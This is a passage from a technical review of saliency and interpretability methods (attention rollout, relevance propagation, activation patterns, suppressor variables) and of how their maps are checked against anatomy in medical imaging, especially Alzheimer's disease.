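Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They removed each word in turn, recorded the change in the prediction, and compared these changes with the attention weights. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller for a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences. The correlation with the gradient was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13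 for rollout, so neither map was a good measure of the model's sensitivity to its input.

Researchers still use rollout in 2026. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) chose it over last-layer attention because it accounts for all the layers.

### Why attention is not contribution

Rollout corrects for mixing in earlier layers, but it uses only the attention weights and ignores the value vectors they multiply (vⱼ in each term Aᵢⱼvⱼ). Suppose the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.9 and patch 2 a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that, at full weight, patch 1's value would raise the disease score by 0.1 and patch 2's would raise it by 5. Patch 2 then contributes more than five times as much as patch 1 (0.5 versus 0.09), despite its lower attention weight.

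An attention weight is never negative, even when the value it multiplies lowers the score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident. For models that answer questions about photographs, confidence rose instead in 40% of cases. An attention map of a scan may be brightest over healthy tissue that lowers the model's score for the disease.

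Rollout also leaves out the small network in each layer, which can amplify or erase the information that attention passes on. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of what attention passes on, not of exactly how the tokens change. Rollout doesn't use the class score either, so a network with one output for disease and another for health has the same rollout map for both outputs.

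Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, brought the class score in. If y is the score, the gradient with respect to one attention weight is

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

This is how much token j's value would change the score per unit of attention. Multiplying it by the weight gives the contributions in the example above, 0.09 and 0.5, which the weights alone did not show. When Liu and colleagues multiplied attention by its gradient, the share of cases in which the top-weighted input had the wrong sign fell from 40% to 6%.

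Chefer and colleagues multiply the gradient by a relevance score rather than by the attention weight itself. The relevance Rₗ comes from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that they adapted to residual connections. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and chain the layers as rollout does:

Āₗ = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇Aₗ × Rₗ)

C = Ā_L · … · Ā₂ · Ā₁

The multiplication inside the brackets is element by element, and the map is again the class token's row. They compared methods by masking the most relevant pixels of photographs first and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for last-layer attention. Overlap with the objects' outlines was 62%, 55% and 46%, respectively. Applying their formula to the last layer alone gave 18.0% and 60%, so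 most of the gain over rollout came from the gradient and relevance rather than from chaining the layers. The maps are specific to a class, but like Grad-CAM maps they omit the evidence against that class.

### Bright patches in the background

Some large vision transformers attend strongly to a few patches of empty background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). In DINOv2, a model trained on photographs without labels, about 2% of tokens had norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. These tokens were at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

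Darcet and colleagues then tested what the tokens contained. A simple classifier could identify an ordinary token's position in the image 42% of the time, but a large token's position only 23% of the time. A classifier given a single large token could name the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79% accuracy, compared with 17% for an ordinary token. They interpret this to mean that the network reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image.

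This makes the bright spots hard to interpret. The class token may draw on a background token, so the map can correctly show where attention goes and still mislead about the anatomy. If the same thing happened in a brain scan, a bright patch outside the head could represent information collected from the hippocampus. Cropping the background out of the map would hide the patch but wouldn't show where the information came from.

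The proposed remedy is to give the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with registers, the large tokens disappeared from the image and accuracy barely changed. Retraining may not be necessary, because *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified the neurons that create the large tokens and edited their activity to imitate registers.

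Not every vision transformer has the problem. The original DINO doesn't, and among the six DINOv2 sizes tested only the three largest do, though two other training methods produce it even in ViT-Base. A researcher therefore has to check the specific model, ideally by plotting the norms and looking for a separate cluster of large ones. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which compares several architectures, defines outliers as the top 2% of norms in each model. Every model has outliers under that definition, so they don't by themselves show that a model has artefacts.

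### The dispute over attention as explanation

The question of whether attention explains a prediction came from language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network processes the words in order and a single attention layer then weights them. They argued that if attention explains the output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the output.

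Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately, which suggests that mixing between words partly explains the weak correlation. In one negative review, the original attention fell on the word "waste", but a search for alternative weights found a set concentrated on "was" that gave the same output.

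Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second argument. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one review at a time, separately from the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Finding an alternative explanation also doesn't prove the original wrong, since attention might be one of several valid explanations. Some of the datasets were also poor tests. On a set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention.

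They also passed attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without context. On hospital notes about diabetes, this model scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently carried information about which words mattered. But on notes about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.

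"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wrote the second, were convinced by the first paper's evidence that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance. This result matters most for saliency maps, because they rank image regions by importance. Their defence of attention shows that it can be informative, which is a lower standard than faithfulness.

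More recent evidence is also unfavourable. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared attention across large language models answering yes-or-no questions. One model's average attention typically explained about 90% of the variation in another's, but under 1% of the variation in how removing a sentence changed the other model's answer. The second comparison is demanding, because the effects of removal agreed only moderately between models. Still, similar attention patterns in several models are weak evidence that the models rely on the same inputs.

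### How the architecture changes the ranking

Vision researchers have since examined whether the best saliency method depends on the network. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks to recognise defects in maps of silicon wafers. They deleted pixels in order of saliency and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, where lower is better. A ViT with rollout scored 0.21, while two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer, all with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.43 and 0.53. Rollout doesn't apply to Swin, which uses attention only within local windows and has no class token.

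Jia and colleagues suggest that a method is more faithful when it uses the operations that produce the network's decision, but their own controls limit that conclusion. RISE, which treats the network as a black box and averages many random masks, weighting each by the resulting probability, scored about 0.1 on all four networks, better than rollout on the ViT. When they blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the networks reversed.

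Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ViT-Base, CLIP and the convolutional network ResNet-50. CLIP's image network has the same design as ViT-Base but was trained to match pictures with text. They tested the methods on ordinary photographs and ten sets of small medical images, and averaged each method's rank over six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability.

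| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1st | second from last | 7th |
| Grad-CAM | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| Occlusion | 3rd | 5th | 1st |

The difference between ViT-Base and CLIP suggests that training matters as well as architecture. The type of image also matters, since Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 was 2.7 for photographs but 7.8 for CT images. None of the 11 methods was an attention map, so the benchmark can't show whether rollout would have beaten them. It also excluded both chest radiograph datasets in the collection and every image that the network misclassified.

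Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base, but it did worse than last-layer attention in Chefer and colleagues' results and performed weakly on a ViT for chest radiographs. These studies may have calculated Grad-CAM differently. In a ViT that classifies from the class token, the gradient at the final output is zero for every patch, so Grad-CAM has to use some earlier quantity. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention row in the last layer. A paper that reports Grad-CAM on a transformer needs to specify the layer and the quantity used.

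### A comparison with radiologists' annotations

In *Is our attention misplaced?* (*Journal of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, January 2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle directly compared transformer attention with the pixels important to a convolutional network. They trained a ViT-Base and a ResNet-50 to separate healthy from abnormal images in two public collections, one of 18,000 chest radiographs and one of 10,000 mammograms. They made the ViT's maps by rollout and the ResNet's by occlusion, divided the pixels in both into marked and unmarked at a threshold of 0.5, and compared the results with radiologists' boxes or outlines. They measured agreement as the share of pixels that were marked in both the map and the radiologist's annotation or unmarked in both.

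| Images | Network and map | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | ResNet-50, occlusion | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Chest radiographs | ViT, rollout | 77.4% | 94.7% |
| Mammograms | ResNet-50, occlusion | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Mammograms | ViT, rollout | 95.5% | 97.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention is not misplaced. The comparison can't show that attention caused the difference, because the two networks also differed in saliency method and training. The ResNet kept features learned from everyday photographs and trained only a new final classifier, while the ViT first learned to reconstruct masked medical images from the same collection.

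The measure of agreement is a bigger problem, because it counts shared background as agreement. If a tumour covers 2% of a mammogram and the map marks a different 2%, the two agree on 96% of pixels without overlapping. A blank map would score 98% on that image and 100% on any image without an annotation. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about half the mammograms in the test set were healthy. A blank map would therefore have scored higher than the ViT's 97.0% unless the outlines covered more than about 6% of the average malignant image. The lesions in Jaheen's mammograms were typically much smaller than that.

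## Reading the weights of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an image by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The classifier predicts disease if the score f(x) is above zero. Many people regard linear classifiers as easy to interpret because they have no layers to trace and their gradient is the same for every image. A weight map shows each weight at the image position of its feature.

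The features may be the voxels themselves. In *Making use of longitudinal information in pattern recognition*, Aksman, Lythgoe and colleagues (2016) trained linear classifiers to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia from healthy people. Each scan had 356,365 voxels, and each feature recorded how much a voxel expanded or shrank during registration. One comparison included only 47 people, and countless sets of weights can separate so few scans perfectly. They used a support vector machine, which is trained to find the weights that leave the widest gap between the groups. The weight map therefore depends on the training method as well as on the scans.

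Other studies use the volumes of atlas regions as features and colour each region by its weight. Measuring the hippocampus in cubic centimetres instead of cubic millimetres makes its weight 1,000 times larger without changing any prediction, so researchers usually rescale every feature to the same spread before training.

Researchers also commonly freeze a trained neural network and train only a new linear classifier on its features. Each of the classifier's weights applies to one of these features, which may have no position in the image. A filter can have a large weight merely because it cancels noise in another filter's response. Class activation maps use such weights, so they share this weakness.

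### A large weight on a channel without signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the best classifier may need a large weight on a feature that carries no information about the class. They call each feature a channel because the argument applies to both voxels and electrodes.

In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, which are equal in size even though channel 2 contains no signal.

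Their second example has two equally common classes, whose mean values in the two channels are

μ₊ = (1.5, 0) and μ₋ = (−1.5, 0)

Within each class, the channels follow a normal distribution with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30, so when noise raises channel 1, channel 2 tends to fall. Channel 2 has the same mean and variance in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

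The best possible classifier for this problem is linear discriminant analysis, which has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) · [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

Σ⁻¹(3, 0) = (1/0.063) · (0.45, 0.90), which is proportional to (1, 2)

Channel 2 carries no information about the class on its own, but it gets twice the weight of channel 1 because it reveals some of the noise in channel 1. Dividing the covariance by the variance of channel 2 gives −0.30/0.15 = −2, so the best estimate of the noise in channel 1 is −2x₂. Subtracting this from channel 1 gives x₁ + 2x₂. The class means stay 3 apart, but the noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, and the share of wrong predictions falls from about 7% to 1%.

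Regional brain volumes could produce the same effect. People with larger heads tend to have larger hippocampi, so a small hippocampus is stronger evidence of disease in a person with a large head. A classifier could therefore give a large weight to a region that the disease spares, because that region's volume helps it account for head size.

### From weights to activation patterns

A classifier goes from the data to an estimate of the signal. To find out where the signal is present in the data, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues construct a model that goes in the opposite direction. Suppose the classifier computes one or more outputs ŝ = Wᵀx, where each column of W holds the weights for one output, and x and ŝ have means of zero. The reverse model is

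x = Aŝ + ε

Each column of A is an activation pattern, which gives the strength and direction with which one output appears in every feature. The remainder ε is uncorrelated with the outputs. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging over the data removes ε and leaves ΣₓW = AΣₛ, so

A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹

Here Σₓ is the covariance of the data with all classes pooled, and Σₛ is the covariance of the outputs. For a single output, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the score, divided by the variance of the score.

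In the example, pooling the classes adds the variance between their means, 1.5² = 2.25, to channel 1:

Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Σₓ(1, 2) = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in channel 1 only. For 356,365 voxels, Σₓ would have about 127 billion entries, but a program can avoid building it by computing the covariance between each voxel and the score separately.

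A weight is the change in the score when one feature rises by one unit and all the others stay fixed. An entry in the activation pattern is the average change in a feature, across the people in the dataset, when the score rises by one unit. The weight map and the activation pattern are proportional if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, but brain measurements are hardly ever uncorrelated.

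Weights can mislead in other ways. The table shows what happens in the example when only the difference between the class means in channel 2 changes.

| Difference in channel 2 (positive class minus negative class) | Best weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| −0.5 | (1, 1.3) | (1, −0.17) |
| −0.88 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.29) |

When the class difference in channel 2 is −0.5, the channel has a positive weight even though its values are lower in the positive class. When the difference is −0.88, the classes lie more than two standard deviations apart in channel 2, but its weight is zero because it adds no information to channel 1. Researchers nevertheless read group differences from the signs of weights. *Brain Metabolism Changes in Patients Infected with HTLV-1* inferred from widespread positive weights that the patients' brains had lower metabolism than healthy people's.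 That may be true, but the weights are not evidence for it.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance was in the upper left and upper right. They trained three versions of logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. All three had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

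Ordinary weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern, compared with 0.76 for a version that favours small weights and 0.65 for one that sets many weights to zero. The activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Setting most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier may still need the uninformative channels to predict well.

Activation patterns can mark features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier receives rescaled ventricular and hippocampal volumes, which have a correlation of −0.6, but uses only the ventricular volume. Its weights are (1, 0), but its activation pattern is (1, −0.6). The hippocampus appears in the pattern because it tends to be smaller in people with large ventricles, although changing its volume alone would not affect the score. An activation pattern can therefore match the anatomy of Alzheimer's disease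 without being faithful to the classifier.

### The two maps on real brain data

Aksman and colleagues published weight maps and activation patterns for their dementia classifiers, alongside maps of the t-statistic, which compares the two groups at each voxel separately. The activation patterns closely resembled the t-statistic maps, but the weight maps differed greatly from both. In one of the two datasets, the activation patterns showed the expected enlargement of the ventricles in people with very mild dementia. The researchers made the comparison by eye, on groups of 47 and 49 people.

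When there are far more voxels than scans, a linear classifier can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so its scores on those scans nearly match the labels. A voxel's covariance with the label is proportional to the difference between the group means at that voxel, and the t-statistic is the same difference divided by its standard error. An activation pattern computed from the training scans will therefore look like a group-difference map almost regardless of what the classifier has learned.

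In Aksman and colleagues' study, the classifiers trained on the full follow-up scans had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies in patients and healthy people) of 53% and 59%, neither significantly better than chance. Their activation patterns still resembled the t-statistic maps. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. Even with an accurate classifier, a match between the pattern and known anatomy may only confirm that the groups differ there, which a researcher could have found without training a classifier.

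Scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) allow a more independent check, because physics determines how the signal from a source in the brain spreads to the electrodes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues extracted five rhythms from one person's recording and compared the weights and the pattern of each with the field that a single source would produce. Correlations with the best-fitting source were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

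Some brain-imaging studies now report activation patterns instead of weights. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* does so on the grounds that weights optimised for prediction don't show each feature's true contribution. *Neuroanatomy Reflects Individual Variability in Impulsivity in Youth* also cites the patterns' better reliability.

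### Suppressor variables in other saliency methods

Channel 2 in the worked example is a suppressor variable, unrelated to the target but useful for cancelling noise. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. In their simulation, average blood sugar is

G = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate intake + 40 if the patient has diabetes

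with some random variation, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 125 makes diabetes almost certain in someone who ate nothing, but very unlikely in someone with a carbohydrate intake of 100, because breakfast alone explains the reading. A good classifier must therefore lower the diabetes score as carbohydrate intake rises. Someone who read the weight as a medical finding would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

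Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use suppressors to define a minimum requirement for saliency methods. A method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are individually associated with the target:

eⱼ ≠ 0 implies that xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

Here eⱼ is the importance of feature j, and y is the target. They call the property necessary but not sufficient, since even a method that marked no feature as important would have it.

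Many popular methods lack the property even for linear classifiers. For one person from the positive class in the worked example, noise has lowered channel 1 from 1.5 to 0.5 and raised channel 2 from 0 to 0.5. The score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the classifier has corrected the error completely. The table shows how different methods would explain this score. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the input, and Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

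| Method | Value for feature j | Channels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | wⱼ | 1 and 2 |
| LIME | proportional to wⱼ | ratio of 1 to 2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | wⱼxⱼ | 0.5 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | wⱼxⱼ | 0.5 and 1 |
| Shapley values, treating features as independent | wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ) | 0.5 and 1 |
| Activation pattern | covariance of xⱼ with the score, divided by the variance of the score | 1 and 0 |

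Every method except the activation pattern gives channel 2, the suppressor, twice the importance of channel 1. Marking only the most important feature would be worse, because it would mark only the suppressor.

Kindermans and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that relevance propagation and two gradient-based methods don't give the correct explanation of a linear model. They argued that a method for deep networks should at least work on linear models, which are the simplest neural networks. One of their alternatives, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the activation pattern. In the worked example, this gives (1 × 1, 2 × 0) = (1, 0). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends activation patterns to individual predictions of non-linear models.

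*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a similar problem with an adjustable correlation between the two features. Whenever the noise was correlated, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual Shapley values all gave the suppressor some importance. Every method that gave it none used the correlations in the training data.

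One version of Shapley values takes those correlations into account but still credits the suppressor. In the worked example, channel 2 gets no credit when it comes before channel 1 but gets credit for the correction when it comes after, and the method averages the two.

These proofs concern a linear problem with two features. They show that the methods cannot guarantee the statistical association property, but they do not show how often suppressors dominate the saliency maps of deep networks. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will often have some relation to the target, which makes their correct importance unclear.

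### Faithful to the model or to the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude from these results that popular methods cannot reliably be used to check a model, discover biology or find targets for treatment. They argue that all three uses require marked features to be associated with the prediction target, which these methods don't ensure.

The usual tests of faithfulness don't reveal the problem. Removing channel 2 makes the classifier less accurate, so a map that marks channel 2 passes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues want researchers to first state what a user needs to know as a formal problem, then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known answer.

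Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a feature. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* describes a hypothetical model that adds two measures of brain connectivity to predict a target. The first equals the target minus the effect of head motion, and the second equals the effect of head motion, so their sum is exactly the target. If a programmer changes only the second measure, the prediction changes, so in that sense the model uses head motion. But if the person had moved more in the scanner, both measures would have changed and the prediction would have stayed the same, because the second measure cancels the effect of motion on the first.

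*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes two senses of importance, a feature's influence on the model and its statistical relation to the target. Critics of the statistical association property can accept this distinction and reply that a saliency map should show influence on the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. It compares two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version changes features independently of one another, and the observational version uses the correlations between features to infer the ones it leaves out.

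A classifier trained to predict which borrowers would default on a loan gives an example of being true to the model. Setting each applicant's most important features to their average values lowered the predicted risk much faster when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values. This result was inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the score by exactly that feature's interventional Shapley value. It still shows that someone who wants to change the model's output needs the features the model uses, including suppressors.

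To illustrate being true to the data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational values recovered more of the 40. However, the simulated noise was unrelated to any gene, so an ideal classifier would have had no suppressors to use. The experiment supports sharing credit among correlated features, but it doesn't show that observational values avoid crediting suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues proved that these values can credit suppressors.

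Chen and colleagues also found that observational values can be unfaithful to the model. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, its observational values were nonzero, although it was not an input to the model. Its interventional values were correctly zero.

The reply is right about faithfulness, because a map that left out channel 2 would misdescribe how the classifier in the worked example computes its score. But the reply also limits what a comparison with anatomy can show. If a faithful map is bright outside the expected regions, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut or correctly cancelling noise. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that saliency alone cannot distinguish these cases, even for a watermark.

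The statistical association property can also exclude features that matter. Martin and Haufe point out that two features may be informative only in combination. Suppose each of two features is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to leave both unmarked. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that handles such combinations without crediting suppressors. However, it requires knowing which variables cause which, and nobody has that information for the hundreds of thousands of voxels in a brain scan.

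Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, asked how often misleading weights occur in practice. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in one patient with epilepsy and kept 38 good channels. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition. The background noise was real, but they knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the number of channels with the signal from 2 to 38 and the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the noise.

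Channels without a signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many channels. Misleading weights occurred mainly when the signal was weak. Comparing the conditions one channel at a time also produced false positives, particularly when the signal was strong, so a group-difference map is also an imperfect reference.

The top-ten result depends heavily on how many channels carry the signal. If 36 of the 38 carry it, at most two of the top ten can be wrong. If only two carry it, at least eight of the top ten in a complete ranking will be channels without signal, however small their weights are.

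Signal strength alone may not explain why the misleading weights disappeared. In the worked example, the best weights remain in the ratio 1 to 2 however far apart the class means are. A support vector machine behaves differently because it is trained to leave a wide gap between the classes, and cancelling noise widens that gap little once the classes are far apart. The finding may therefore depend on the type of classifier.

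Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda show that large weights can be a reasonable guide to the signal in some conditions, but they acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a real dataset meets those conditions. This uncertainty affects studies that interpret only the largest weights. *Emotion regulation in bipolar disorder type-I*, for example, extracted regions from the top 5% of positive and negative weights in a classifier of brain activity. It warned that a large weight doesn't directly mean greater activity in one group, but a voxel in the top 5% could also be a suppressor with no group difference. Interpreting large weights is particularly risky in early brain disease, because the differences between patients and healthy people are small compared with the ordinary variation between brains.

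## Choosing the anatomical reference and deciding what a match can show

After producing a saliency map, a researcher chooses the anatomy to compare it with. Many early studies made this comparison only by eye. According to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, most previous work on Alzheimer's disease relied on a visual impression that networks focused on areas such as the hippocampus, amygdala or ventricles. A fixed reference region makes the comparison repeatable, but there are at least six kinds of reference, and they describe different things.

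| Reference | What it describes | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert outline or box | The abnormality a reader saw in this patient's image | Readers disagree, boxes take in healthy tissue, and readers miss faint disease |
| Atlas structure | Where a structure lies in a standard brain | Poor registration, and a standard shape that doesn't fit a shrunken brain |
| Group-difference map | Where the average patient differs from the average healthy person in one dataset | Differences in age or scanner between the groups, and real effects too small to detect |
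| Meta-analysis | Where many earlier studies reported group differences | Unpublished negative results, imprecise locations, and tissue that the studies didn't measure |
| Tissue finding | Disease seen under a microscope in this patient | Few sampled sites, and sometimes years between the scan and the autopsy |
| Reader's gaze | Where a reader looked | Readers also look at healthy structures to rule out disease |

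None of these six references records what the classifier used, because people can produce them all without running it. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compared a chest radiograph classifier with two altered versions, one changed to move the saliency into the expert's outline and the other to move it out. All three were about equally accurate, with an AUC (the chance of scoring a random diseased image above a random healthy one) of 0.83 or 0.84. But the Grad-CAM map hit the outlined area in 11% of cases for the original, 58% for the version with saliency moved in and 3% for the version with it moved out. The outlines and the saliency method were the same each time, so each score applies to the model and method together.

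### How references go wrong

An expert's outline is the reference most specific to the individual patient, but it isn't exact. *Contrastive Mask Fidelity* (2026) examined hand-drawn outlines in aerial and satellite images, where objects are often easier to see than a tumour, and found that some missed or distorted an object's true extent. Even a perfect outline may be the wrong target. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out that scoring a map against a whole object assumes the classifier needs all of it, when a face may be enough to recognise an animal. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a tumour by its ragged edge alone.

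An atlas is convenient because one outline of each structure serves every patient, but small registration errors matter more for small structures. If the hippocampus were a rod 10 mm thick, a sideways registration error of 2 mm would put a quarter of it outside the atlas region. Outlining the structures on each patient's own scan reduces this problem. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* did so with FastSurfer, a program that labels brain regions automatically, and then measured the saliency in each region. However, such an outline shows only where the hippocampus is, not whether it is diseased.

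A group-difference map shows the average effects of disease. In *Deep learning detection of informative features in tau PET*, a classifier used scans that show tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Its saliency maps marked the hippocampus, thalamus and fusiform gyrus, among other regions, and a voxel-by-voxel map of the differences between patients and healthy people marked similar ones. When a classifier and a group comparison use the same scans, any flaws in the scans affect both. Suppose most of the patients had been scanned on an older machine that blurred the temporal lobes. Both maps could then mark the temporal lobes because of the blurring rather than the disease.

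Tissue findings are the firmest evidence that a patient has a disease, but they don't guarantee that the scan shows it. Ahmadi, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co-pathology accelerates brain aging*, studied Lewy bodies, clumps of a misfolded protein that also occur in Parkinson's disease. They cite work in which patients with both Alzheimer's and Lewy bodies had metabolic changes at the back of the brain that exceeded the shrinkage visible on MRI. If an MRI scan doesn't contain a change, a classifier's failure to mark it shouldn't count as an error. They also cite autopsy studies that found Lewy bodies in roughly 30–50% of confirmed Alzheimer's cases, so a reference for "Alzheimer's disease" describes many brains that also have a second disease.

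### Alzheimer's maps against a large meta-analysis

Alzheimer's disease is a good test for saliency maps because its anatomy is some of the best established of any brain disorder. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, summarise a comparison of saliency maps with a large meta-analysis. They trained five 3D convolutional networks on scans from 250 people with Alzheimer's and 252 healthy people. The best network classified 87% of scans correctly in cross-validation, where each scan is classified by a network that wasn't trained on it.

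The reference combined 773 affected locations reported by 77 studies that had compared the local amount of brain tissue in patients and healthy people. According to the journal version, *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease* (2023), these studies were independent of the database that supplied the scans. This is an advantage over a group-difference map made from the same scans, because a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to recur in 77 others.

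The researchers used three methods to make maps from the best network and measured the Dice overlap, which is 0 if two regions share no voxels and 1 if they are identical. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a more detailed gradient map. The researchers also made maps from a linear support vector machine.

| Map | Best Dice overlap with the meta-analysis |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 |
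| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.502 |
| Support vector machine, weights | 0.479 |
| Support vector machine, activation pattern | 0.363 |

If the two regions are equal in size, a Dice overlap of 0.55 means 55% of each region's voxels also lie in the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that the maps overlap well with the meta-analysis and that deep networks can produce more meaningful representations than linear models.

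The second conclusion depends heavily on which linear map the networks are compared with. The 2025 summary uses the activation pattern, which scored 0.363. The preprint *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) used the weights, which scored 0.479, only slightly below relevance propagation. The activation pattern should have matched the meta-analysis better than the weights did, because it shows where the groups differ, which is what the meta-analysis collects. Its lower score suggests that the overlap also depends on other properties of a map, such as its smoothness or extent.

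The figures are also optimistic because the researchers tuned each map to the reference before scoring it, trying many combinations of smoothing and threshold and keeping the highest value. The preprint does not report what overlap a map with no information about the disease would reach after the same tuning.

In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen and colleagues trained networks on 854 people with dementia and 854 healthy people. The average relevance map of correctly classified patients had a correlation of 0.64 with a meta-analysis. The correlation was 0.41 for a network trained to recognise a person's sex and 0.40 for a network with random weights. Part of the agreement evidently comes from features common to many maps of the brain, perhaps because saliency tends to follow tissue and avoid the empty background.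 The dementia network still did clearly better than these two controls, so some of its agreement came from learning about dementia.

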